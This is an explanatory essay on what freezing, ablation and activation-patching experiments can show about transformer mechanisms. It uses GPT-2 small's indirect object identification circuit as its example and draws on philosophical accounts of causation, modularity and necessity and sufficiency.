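# What freezing and ablation experiments can and cannot show about neural network mechanisms

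## What does it mean to freeze or ablate part of a neural network?

In a freezing or ablation experiment, a researcher holds one part of an artificial neural network at a fixed value or removes it, then records what happens to the network's behaviour. These experiments are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour and how they do it. The field exists because nobody designs the inner workings of a large network by hand. Training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are right. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every weight, but Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that even a complete mathematical description of this kind would not explain why the network behaves as it does in a particular case.

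Biologists often approach a similar problem in a similar way, by knocking out a gene or silencing part of the brain. Millière and Buckner call ablation the simplest intervention on either biological or artificial neural networks. Early researchers disabled units at random, mostly to show that performance declines gradually with damage. Later researchers targeted units they suspected of performing specific functions. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), causal work of this kind spread widely after 2020, when Vig and colleagues published a way of scoring single neurons and attention heads by their effect on a language model's output.

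A "component" is any part of a network that a researcher can manipulate separately, such as a neuron (one number in a layer's output), an attention head, a whole layer or a set of weights. It can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Directions are harder to work with because no single unit corresponds to a direction, so researchers need an additional tool to find one.

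### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert"), and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the small model used as an example below). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which modifies them.

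Each layer modifies a vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. For each token position, one layer does this:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

So at any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A late layer can use what a very early layer added without the layers between having to pass it along. Removing a component means deleting one term from this sum, and all later layers then compute from what remains.

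The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel, and heads are the only parts that move information from one token position to another. Each head uses its own learned weights to compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To process the current token, the head multiplies that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, then converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one. Researchers say that the head "attends" more to tokens with larger proportions. The head then averages the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. The query and key weights therefore determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output weights determine what it copies from them. The other half of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a small network of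 neurons that processes each position separately.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size (some models, including GPT-2, subtract the average first). A final matrix converts the result into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Normalisation slightly complicates experiments because the divisor depends on the entire stream, so deleting one component's output rescales the contributions of all the others. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured a layer's contribution to the logits in *The Hydra Effect*, they avoided this rescaling by keeping the divisor at its value from the undisturbed run.

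Most experiments below report the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the alternatives. A component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit raises the margin by 2, but it may raise that answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The margin is also unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. Its weakness is that it grows when the wrong answer's logit falls as well as when the right answer's logit rises.

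### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzed how GPT-2 small performs one narrow task. GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which was small even in 2022 and is tiny now. The case remains useful because the analysis was so detailed, and researchers still study the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) included it among six tasks run on newer models of up to four billion parameters.

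In the indirect object identification task, the model has to supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the average margin of the right name over the wrong one was 3.56, which corresponds to rating "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of cases. The average probability of the right name was only 49 percent, presumably because a sentence that ends in "gave a drink to" can also continue with "the" or "his". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model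 on the same task, most likely because it used a stricter test than a choice between two names.

Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the answer. They are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), and Wang and colleagues called them name-mover heads. At the last position in the sentence, they place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object and copy what they find there into the stream. To test the copying separately, the researchers took the stream at a name, passed it through a head's value and output weights, and checked whether that name had one of the five highest logits. It did more than 95 percent of the time for each name mover and less than 20 percent of the time for an average head.

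Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), keep the name movers from attending to "John" by altering their queries. The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The researchers proposed a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The 26 include a few backup heads, which take over the copying if someone removes the name movers.

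### Three experiments called freezing

In the first kind of experiment called freezing or ablation, a researcher holds one component's output at a reference value and lets the rest of the network run. For example, to ablate attention head 9.9, the researcher runs the model on a sentence as usual up to layer 9, replaces the vector that head 9.9 computes there, and lets the later layers run on the altered residual stream. The weights don't change, and the substitution affects only that run. This tests whether the model's answer depends on the head's output for that sentence. Mueller and colleagues write the result as the score with the component at its natural value minus the score with the component at the substitute value. This difference is a total effect because everything downstream may respond to the substitution.

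If the researcher holds head 9.9 at the vector it would have produced anyway, nothing changes, so the reference value has to come from somewhere else.

Freezing is no longer trivial in the second sense of the word, where something upstream has changed. Wang and colleagues use "freezing" to mean editing an early activation (a component's output on a given input) and then resetting a later one to its value from the unedited run on the same sentence. To measure how much head 9.9 affects the logits directly, with no other head passing the change along, they recorded every head's output on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then ran the original sentence again, gave head 9.9 its output from the altered version, held all other heads at their original outputs, and measured the margin. *HydraHead* (2026), which scores attention heads in a newer model, uses the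 same method and freezes every downstream attention output at its clean value. Both studies let the MLP layers respond, so the "direct" effect they measure is looser than the textbook one, which requires holding all the other components fixed.

The third experiment freezes weights during training. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the query and key weights of transformers at their random starting values and trained all the other weights. In a second variant, they froze the MLP weights instead. This tests whether a network has to learn anything in the frozen component to acquire a skill. With random query and key weights, the networks quite often acquired the skill anyway.

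A component with frozen weights still runs. A head with frozen query and key weights still attends to different tokens in different sentences, and its attention can even change during training because its input changes. To rule this out, Dong and colleagues built a further model in which the attention proportions were random and identical for every input. The interpretation of a freezing experiment also depends on what the weights had learned before they were frozen. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) froze the attention heads of a model that had already learned language, and tested whether the remaining weights could learn to reproduce a new passage word for word. Because the frozen heads were already trained, success would show that the model could reuse them, but would be little evidence of whether it could have done without them.

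A result from one of these experiments therefore does not carry over to the others. A network may score well with attention heads whose query and key weights were never trained, yet fail as soon as someone deletes the outputs of those heads.

### Ablation and the replacement value

An ablation is a freezing experiment of the first kind in which the substitute value is meant to remove the component's information. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter has to choose a substitute, and the results can depend heavily on that choice. Three choices are common.

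Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on attention heads to Michel, Levy and Neubig in 2019, who switched off the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time. The method is easy to run, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream for every sentence, later layers may have come to depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with the rest of the head's output.

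Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the present input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The choice of reference inputs therefore determines which information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in place of "Mary", "John" and "John", which preserved the grammar and erased the names. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have erased less, because one name occurs twice in all of them, and the average would have preserved that fact.

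Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different input, so the replacement is a vector the component really produces. However, a single alternative input can be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect varied considerably between alternative prompts, and they used 15 of them.

All of this assumes that the experimenter is changing the right vector, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. GPT-2's code places the results of a layer's 12 heads side by side in a row and multiplies the row by one output matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing head 9.9 correctly means zeroing its section of the row before the multiplication. Zeroing a section of the same width afterwards removes part of the mixture of all 12 heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared the two procedures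 on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The effects measured for the 144 heads were practically uncorrelated between the two procedures (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another. It differs from resample ablation, at least in emphasis, in that the experimenter matches the inputs more carefully. The two sentences should differ in only one respect, so that any effect of the copy must come from that difference.

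Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example pair of sentences for this task. In the wording used above, the clean sentence ends with "John gave a drink to", and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted sentence is the same except that it ends with "Mary gave a drink to", and the answer is "John". The margin is "Mary" minus "John" in both runs, so it is positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one.

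One can now copy in either direction. To patch a clean value into the corrupted run, the experimenter runs the corrupted sentence, overwrites one component's output with the recording from the clean run, and looks for movement towards "Mary". The literature calls this denoising. To patch a corrupted value into the clean run, the experimenter runs the clean sentence with one output from the corrupted recording and looks for damage to the preference for "Mary". This is noising. A common yardstick for the first direction, used for instance in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), is the share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores:

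share restored = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the margin is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and a patch raises the corrupted run's margin to 0. The patch has restored 3 of the 6 points lost, or half.

Nanda patched the whole residual stream in this way, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the second mention of the subject mattered, because the two sentences first differ there. Around layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, the effect shifted to the last position in the sentence. Patching the positions in between had little effect.

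Patching can only trace what differs between the two sentences. Both of Nanda's sentences contain two names and a gift, so the experiment can't show how the model recognises a name or works out that a recipient should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the parts that respond to the language and may not affect recall of the fact.

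Researchers commonly use denoising to test whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour and noising to test whether it is necessary. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, labels the two modes this way. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same terms but warn that denoising and noising are not symmetric and can pick out different components. A clean value also carries the effects of every earlier component that helped produce it. In the extreme case, copying the clean stream at the last position after the final layer restores the margin completely, because the model computes the logits from that alone.

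## When does freezing a component count as a causal intervention?

If the margin drops when a researcher zeroes head 9.9, it is natural to conclude that the head causes the margin. How much that conclusion says depends on what "causes" means, and here Millière and Buckner turn to the philosopher James Woodward, who ties causation to manipulation. On Woodward's account, a cause is something one could in principle change in order to change the effect. The definition in Woodward's *Mechanistic Explanation* (2013) comes to this:

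X causes Y in background conditions B if and only if some possible intervention on X, made in B, would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values.

The definition requires an intervention because two things can be correlated without one causing the other. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. Similarly, every head in GPT-2 receives information from the same prompt, so a head's output can correlate with the right answer without helping the model produce it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

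### The conditions on an intervention

An intervention on X is a change that can affect Y only by way of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* breaks this down into four conditions, which Woodward developed partly with Christopher Hitchcock:

1. The manipulation alone sets X. Whatever used to determine X no longer has any influence on it.
2. The manipulation does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial without a placebo group can break this condition, because being treated may help patients even if the drug does nothing.
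3. The manipulation does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer needle will still find that the needle predicts storms.
4. The manipulation leaves all other causes of Y at their old values, except those that lie on the path from the manipulation through X to Y.

A manipulation can count as a causal intervention even if no human performs it or could perform it. Woodward says that precisely targeted ablations in neurobiology may qualify.

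Woodward also calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the cause. *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) gives the example of a block sliding down a slope, where the friction on the block equals a constant times the force pressing it against the surface. This relation holds if someone presses somewhat harder, but fails if the force is very large or someone greases the slope. It is still causal, because it only has to hold under some interventions. Woodward (2000) says that invariance comes in degrees, and that a generalisation can be invariant within one domain and have exceptions outside it.

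Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, quotes Woodward's 2008 definition of modularity, which sets two conditions for each equation in a system. The equation must be invariant under some range of interventions on the variables on its right-hand side. It must also be possible to intervene on the variable on its left-hand side in a way that disrupts only that equation.

Modularity requires only that the relations among the remaining parts survive an intervention, and those parts may behave differently afterward. In Woodward's example of a chain-reaction machine, a falling golf ball pulls a string, the string releases a toy bus, and the bus rolls down a ramp and hits a rubber ball. If someone cuts the string, the bus stays put and the rubber ball isn't hit. The machine is still modular, because if someone then pushes the bus down the ramp by hand, it hits the rubber ball just as before.

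Ablation studies need modularity because researchers use them to infer what a component does in the intact system from what happens when it is missing. As Woodward points out about gene networks, that inference requires the other components to keep working in the same way after the disturbance.

### A network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats each equation as a separate mechanism that one can change on its own. He writes do(X = x) for replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged.

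A transformer's code already has this form. Take head 9.9 at the last position of the sentence about Mary and John. Let S be the residual streams entering layer 9, h the head's output at that position, o everything else that the attention heads of layer 9 produce, and m the margin. Then:

h = f(S)

o = g(S)

m = k(S, h, o)

The function k stands for the rest of the network, from the MLP of layer 9 to the logits. The operation do(h = a) replaces the first line with h = a. S and o keep their values because neither depends on h. The margin becomes k(S, a, o). Many later components inside k will produce new outputs, but each still computes its output by the same rule.

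This intervention meets the four conditions almost perfectly. The program overwrites h exactly, so S no longer influences it. If the program added a vector to h instead, h would still vary with S, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "soft" intervention. Nothing else in memory changes, provided the code avoids the mistake that Huang found and does not alter all 12 heads at once.

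Hidden common causes can't explain the difference between the two margins either, because both runs use the same prompt and the same weights. Researchers often choose the replacement value by looking at the prompt, for instance by matching "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to". This resembles the experimenter who checks the air pressure first, and it could confound a comparison across different prompts in the same way.

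A researcher can also run a network twice from an identical state, with and without the intervention, and measure the effect on a single sentence, apart from rounding error. A doctor has to compare groups of patients and rely on chance to make the groups alike, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated on the same day. In *Modularity*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls a system epistemically convenient if an experimenter can vary one cause while holding fixed the outside influences on all the others. Few systems seem to fit this description better than a trained network.

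### Every effect compares two values

A structural causal model gives a value of m for each value of h, but a single such value is not yet an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against one of Pearl's definitions, which identifies the causal effect of X = x with the distribution of Y under do(X = x). This lumps the contribution of X together with the contributions of everything else that influences Y. To isolate the contribution of X, one needs a difference between two settings in the same background conditions:

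effect of changing h from a′ to a = (m under do(h = a)) − (m under do(h = a′))

In an ablation, a is usually the head's natural output on the sentence and a′ is the replacement. Suppose the margin is 3.5 with head 9.9's natural output, 3.0 with its average output and 2.0 with zeros. The head's effect is then 0.5 relative to its average and 1.5 relative to zero. Both numbers are correct, because the effect is defined only relative to a replacement value.

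Asking whether the head is a cause of the margin at all is of limited use, because nearly all 144 heads of GPT-2 small are causes in Woodward's sense. His definition requires only that some possible intervention on the head would change the margin. Each head adds its output to a stream that leads to the logits, so an experimenter could almost always find an output vector large enough to change the margin. An ablation that leaves the margin unchanged therefore shows only that the original and ablated values gave the same margin on these sentences, and the head could still be a cause.

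### What exact control leaves open

The do operation applies to whatever variables the researcher has chosen, and it does not determine which ones to choose. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, examines this difficulty for interventionist accounts of explanation. Woodward's main answer is a proportionality requirement, under which a good explanation cites causes that are "just enough" for their effects. But this requirement supplements the definition of cause and does not follow from it.

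In GPT-2 small, each attention head has a value vector of 64 numbers for each token. If we multiply the head's value weights by any invertible matrix and its output weights by the inverse of that matrix, the network's outputs stay the same for every prompt. But the 64 numbers change, so setting the third one to zero is a different experiment with a different result. The head's full output is the same in both versions, which makes it a safer variable to intervene on than any of the 64 coordinates. It may still be too coarse if the head performs two functions at once.

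A manipulation can also be an intervention on one variable but not on another. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of head 9.9 with its output on a sentence about Anna. This is a clean intervention on the vector, since the researcher controls all 768 of its numbers. But the researcher probably wants to draw a conclusion about the name that the head copies, and controlling the numbers does not guarantee control over what they represent. The two vectors may also differ in what they carry about word order, punctuation or the position of the name. If any of these differences affects the margin, the manipulation changes the margin by a route that bypasses the name, much as patients' expectations can affect the results of a drug trial without a placebo group. Matching the two sentences closely makes this less likely.

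The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, common among statisticians, that a causal claim is unclear if its cause could be manipulated in several ways with different results. Claims about "removing the head's information about the names" have this problem, because zeroing, averaging and resampling all remove information from a head and often give different results. Such claims are better stated by naming the operation used.

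The last consideration is the range over which the relation holds. The functions f, g and k are computer code that applies to any vector, so at this level the relations are invariant. But researchers want something simpler than k, such as "when head 9.9 copies a name, the logit of that name rises". Like the friction formula, such a generalisation may hold only within limits. It may hold for the sentence templates on which Wang and colleagues tested the circuit but fail for longer sentences, or for vectors much larger than the head ever produces. These limits belong in Woodward's background conditions B, which in practice include the model, the set of prompts and the values at which the experimenter held everything else.

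### Mitchell's argument from gene knockouts

All of this assumes that disturbing one component does not change the rules that govern the others. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argued in 2008 and 2009 that complex biological systems often violate this assumption. Boone reconstructs her argument and replies to it.

Mitchell starts from experiments in which geneticists disable a gene in mice and find no visible change. She puts the share of such results at about 30 percent, though Boone cites estimates of 10 to 15 percent. In some cases a duplicate gene takes over. Mitchell accepts that these cases are not a serious problem, because a geneticist can find the duplicate and disable both. But if the animal looks normal even with every copy disabled, Mitchell suggests that the network of genes may have reorganised itself, so that the remaining genes interact according to different rules. If so,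 an intervention on one relation has changed the others, and the system isn't modular. She concludes that such systems call for new concepts of causation and new methods of investigation.

Woodward discusses a hypothetical gene network, drawn by the biologist Ralph Greenspan, in which disabling one gene adds and removes links throughout the network. He agrees that the original diagram is not modular, but he does not accept that backup genes are a case of the same kind. If gene 2 becomes active whenever gene 1 fails, knocking out gene 1 changes neither the rule connecting gene 1 to gene 2 nor the rule connecting gene 2 to the trait. A geneticist can confirm this by holding gene 2 inactive while varying gene 1, then disabling gene 1 and varying gene 2.

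Boone first questions the evidence, since an effect that seems to be missing may be one nobody has looked for. Mice without a certain hormone receptor seemed normal on a long list of tests, until researchers made them swim for an unrelated experiment and noticed they stayed wet longer than other mice. Their coats held nearly twice as much water because of a gland defect. One German project re-examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice and found previously unknown changes in 95 percent of them. Boone doesn't claim every such case will turn out this way.

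When a function really does survive, Boone attributes its survival to feedback. A spider that has lost a leg walks badly at first and recovers as its movements adjust, and this recovery is itself an effect of losing the leg. Boone's most detailed case is an experiment by Swensen and Bean (2005) on Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum that fires in bursts. Sodium flowing into the cell is a major driver of the bursts, yet the cells kept bursting when a toxin cut the sodium current by as much as half. The reduced current changed the shape of the electrical pulse, and the altered pulse opened fewer potassium channels, although the rule by which the channels respond to a pulse had not changed. As a result, the potassium current, which works against bursting, also fell by about half.

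This seems right for the toxin, which acts too quickly for the cell to rebuild itself. Boone's reply is less convincing for a second experiment in the same study, on mice that lacked a sodium channel gene from birth. Their cells had grown more calcium channels, and their potassium current had become less responsive to calcium. Boone says that these changes also respect modularity because they are causally downstream of the knockout. But the link between calcium and potassium now follows a different rule, and the 2008 definition requires the other equations to stay the same. One can restore modularity by making the strength of that link a separate variable, with an equation for how it depends on the cell's history. This fits Woodward's view that modularity is a property of a representation of a system, not of the system itself. It also means accepting that the simpler representation was not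 modular, and Boone allows that systems with feedback can appear to violate modularity over longer periods.

### The dispute applied to a forward pass

A single run of a transformer, from prompt to logits, is simpler than the cases either side had in mind. Each layer computes only from the layers before it, so there is no feedback. The weights stay fixed during the run, so the network cannot reorganise in Mitchell's sense.

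The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found can nevertheless make an ablation look like a knockout with no visible effect. In the equations above, removing a name mover changes h, which changes the stream. A backup head in a later layer then computes a different output with the same weights. Like the rubber ball in the chain-reaction machine, it behaves differently because its input has changed. Compensation within a forward pass is therefore an ordinary downstream effect of the ablation and leaves modularity intact. This conclusion is an inference from Woodward's definitions. Boone and Mitchell were writing about living things, not transformers.

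The inference does not make null results easier to interpret. Boone notes that a cause in a system without feedback can seem to have no effect if it acts along two routes that cancel out. His hypothetical example is eating fish, which might lower the risk of dementia through omega-3 fatty acids and raise it by the same amount through mercury. Ablating a name mover could have effects that cancel in the same way, lowering the margin directly and raising it again through the backup head. The remedy is to apply Woodward's test for backup genes by holding the backup heads at their outputs from the undisturbed run and then removing the name movers.

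The inference covers only a single pass with fixed weights. When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes input to the next pass. This creates a loop, but every pass still uses the same functions. If training continues after an ablation, the other weights can adapt, which changes the functions themselves. This case is much closer to Mitchell's reorganised gene network and to the mice that lacked the sodium channel gene from birth.

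The inference also concerns the network's own equations, and a circuit diagram is a separate representation of the network. A diagram might show three name movers that copy the answer and leave out a backup head because it contributes little on ordinary sentences. If an experimenter removes the name movers, the backup head begins to copy names. Anyone who relied on the diagram would think that a new link had appeared, as in Greenspan's drawing. In such cases, Woodward advises suspecting the proposed division into parts. Here the remedy is to add the backup head to the diagram, along with the rule for how it responds to the name movers.

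## What do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean in these experiments?

If GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" after a researcher ablates head 9.9, the researcher may report that the head is not necessary for the task. If copying the head's clean output into a corrupted run restores that preference, the researcher may also call the head sufficient. Both words come from logic, where they mean something much stronger than either experiment can show.

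In logic, when a statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true, P is sufficient for Q and Q is necessary for P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example "if Nellie is an elephant, then she has a trunk". Being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, which is the same as saying that having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. The entry also reports the objection that this standard theory makes the scream in "If you touch me, I'll scream" a necessary condition for the touch, when the scream depends on the touch.

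Interpretability researchers want to know about dependence, and they use the two words for the results of two different experiments:

- A component is necessary if the clean run gives the right answer and stops giving it when the experimenter replaces the component's output.
- A component is sufficient if the corrupted run gives the wrong answer and switches to the right one when the experimenter restores the component's clean output.

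Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda use more careful labels, "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore" the behaviour.

These claims would be much stronger if "necessary" and "sufficient" had their logical meanings. Head 9.9 would be necessary only if the model never preferred the right name without it, on any sentence and with any replacement value. It would be sufficient only if its output guaranteed the right name whatever the rest of the network did, but an experimenter could make the model prefer the wrong name by adding a large vector for "John" to the residual stream. The final residual stream at the last position is logically sufficient, because it alone determines the logits. But no particular value of that stream is necessary, since many other vectors produce the same preference.

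### The dispute in biology

Biologists have argued about the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" for years. Geneticists have used them for about seven decades (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019, *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*). They call a gene necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process, and sufficient if extra or misplaced activity of the gene makes the process occur in excess, or at an unusual time or place. Neuroscientists later applied the same words to silencing and activating neurons. According to a 2018 Nature editorial, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience*, about 3,500 papers a year used the phrase.

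*'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* (Yoshihara and Yoshihara, 2018) prompted the editorial. It argues that the usage is a logical error that causes practical problems. One example in *Nature* is the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*, which biologists often call necessary and sufficient for the retina to develop, although the retina needs other genes too. Another is the command neuron, defined as a neuron that is necessary and sufficient to initiate a behaviour. So few neurons meet this definition that the concept itself has come under suspicion. Even the Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish, has failed to meet it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara propose "indispensable and inducing" instead, but their final advice is to avoid such phrases and state the limits of each experiment.

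Anderson and Sternberg reply that the critics have confused two uses of "necessary and sufficient". The phrase can define a thing, as when a square is defined as a polygon with four equal sides and angles, but in genetics it summarises the results of two experiments. No biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that a piece of DNA in a test tube of water would produce the effect. On this view, the proposed replacements, "indispensable" and "inducing", are just another shorthand.

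They seem right about the vocabulary, since "indispensable" invites the same question as "necessary": under which conditions? But a shorthand works only if readers know what it leaves out. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on which replacement values to use, so a component called "necessary" may have been tested by zeroing, averaging or resampling. Grace Lindsay draws a similar conclusion about neuroscience in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*: "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim". Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, adds that triggering a behaviour reproduces it in one context, which may not reveal how it arises naturally.

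The conditions can matter a great deal. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Researchers had argued in several studies that animals can retrieve memories without it, yet activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. A researcher who relied only on those studies might never have tried activating it.

Anderson and Sternberg concede one ambiguity that also affects neural networks. If silencing a population of neurons stops a behaviour and activating the same population triggers it, different neurons within the population may be responsible for the two results. They recommend calling the neurons necessary and sufficient "as a population". Similarly, a layer of 12 attention heads may pass both tests even if no single head would pass both, or even one.

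### Two components joined by AND or by OR

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C connects to the output. Suppose A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the model answers correctly when C is on. Ablating a component switches it off, and restoring it switches it on. C can combine its inputs in two ways.

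| Experiment | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, ablate A | Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives |
| Clean run, ablate B | Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives |
| Clean run, ablate both | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Corrupted run, restore A | No change | Behaviour returns |
| Corrupted run, restore B | No change | Behaviour returns |
| Corrupted run, restore both | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |
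| **Found by ablating one at a time** | **A and B** | **Neither** |
| **Found by restoring one at a time** | **Neither** | **A and B** |

Each part is necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit. The two columns mirror each other because "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false. If we swap "on" and "off", an OR becomes an AND and a restoration becomes an ablation.

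Real components are rarely either on or off, but graded ones can behave in much the same way. Let A and B each be 1 when on and 0 when off, and let C's output be σ(8A + 8B − 4), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. C's output is then almost exactly 1 with both on, 0.98 with one on and 0.02 with neither, so C acts as an OR. If we change the constant from −4 to −12, the three outputs become 0.98, 0.02 and almost exactly 0, so C acts as an AND. A and B do the same thing in both versions, so whether they count as necessary depends on C's threshold.

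Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which each part contributes separately. Both methods reveal both parts of an ADDER. They applied the scheme to the connections between components in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

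Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one connection of an OR gate had little effect, but that was almost guaranteed, because a connection got this label only if noising had missed it. It is more persuasive that OR gates almost always joined connections from components with the same function, whereas AND gates typically joined different functions. The labels still depend on how many connections the researchers kept with each method. If they keep many more with noising than with denoising, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers, which is sensible but doesn't show that they chose the right number.

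The order of the ablations matters too. Suppose an experimenter ablates A in an OR circuit, sees no effect and leaves A ablated. Ablating B now breaks the behaviour, so B looks necessary. If the experimenter had started with B, A would have looked necessary instead. Some automated searches prune a network this way, one connection at a time.

Sufficiency depends on the corrupted prompt. In another imaginary example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. If the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel", restoring the same output should bring back "Prize", so the head would be sufficient only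 in this second experiment.

### Overdetermination and Mackie's account of causes

Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes at once, each of which would have been enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and it shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. David Lewis defined causal dependence by asking whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. By that test, the shattering depends on neither throw.

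Backup heads are a different case, which philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have done the damage only if hers had missed. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in language models but had not demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, because the effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported a year later may be examples of simultaneous overdetermination, but a downstream change that compensates for the loss of one connection could produce a similar result. Mueller recommends both ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones, since the second experiment can reveal causes the first misses.

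The philosopher J. L. Mackie had a way of calling something a cause even when it is neither necessary nor sufficient. In Mackie (1965), *Causes and Conditions*, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. It wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a well-placed sprinkler. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, and without the short circuit the rest would not have been. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. More formally:

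A factor A is an INUS condition of an outcome P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

This describes a name mover fairly well. P is the model's preference for "Mary", and A is the copying of "Mary" by head 9.9. X includes the S-inhibition heads that keep head 9.9 from attending to "John", and Y covers every other route to the answer. Ablating head 9.9 tests whether A made a difference given the X and Y of that run. If the model still prefers "Mary" after the ablation, A may still be part of a sufficient set, with Y also present.

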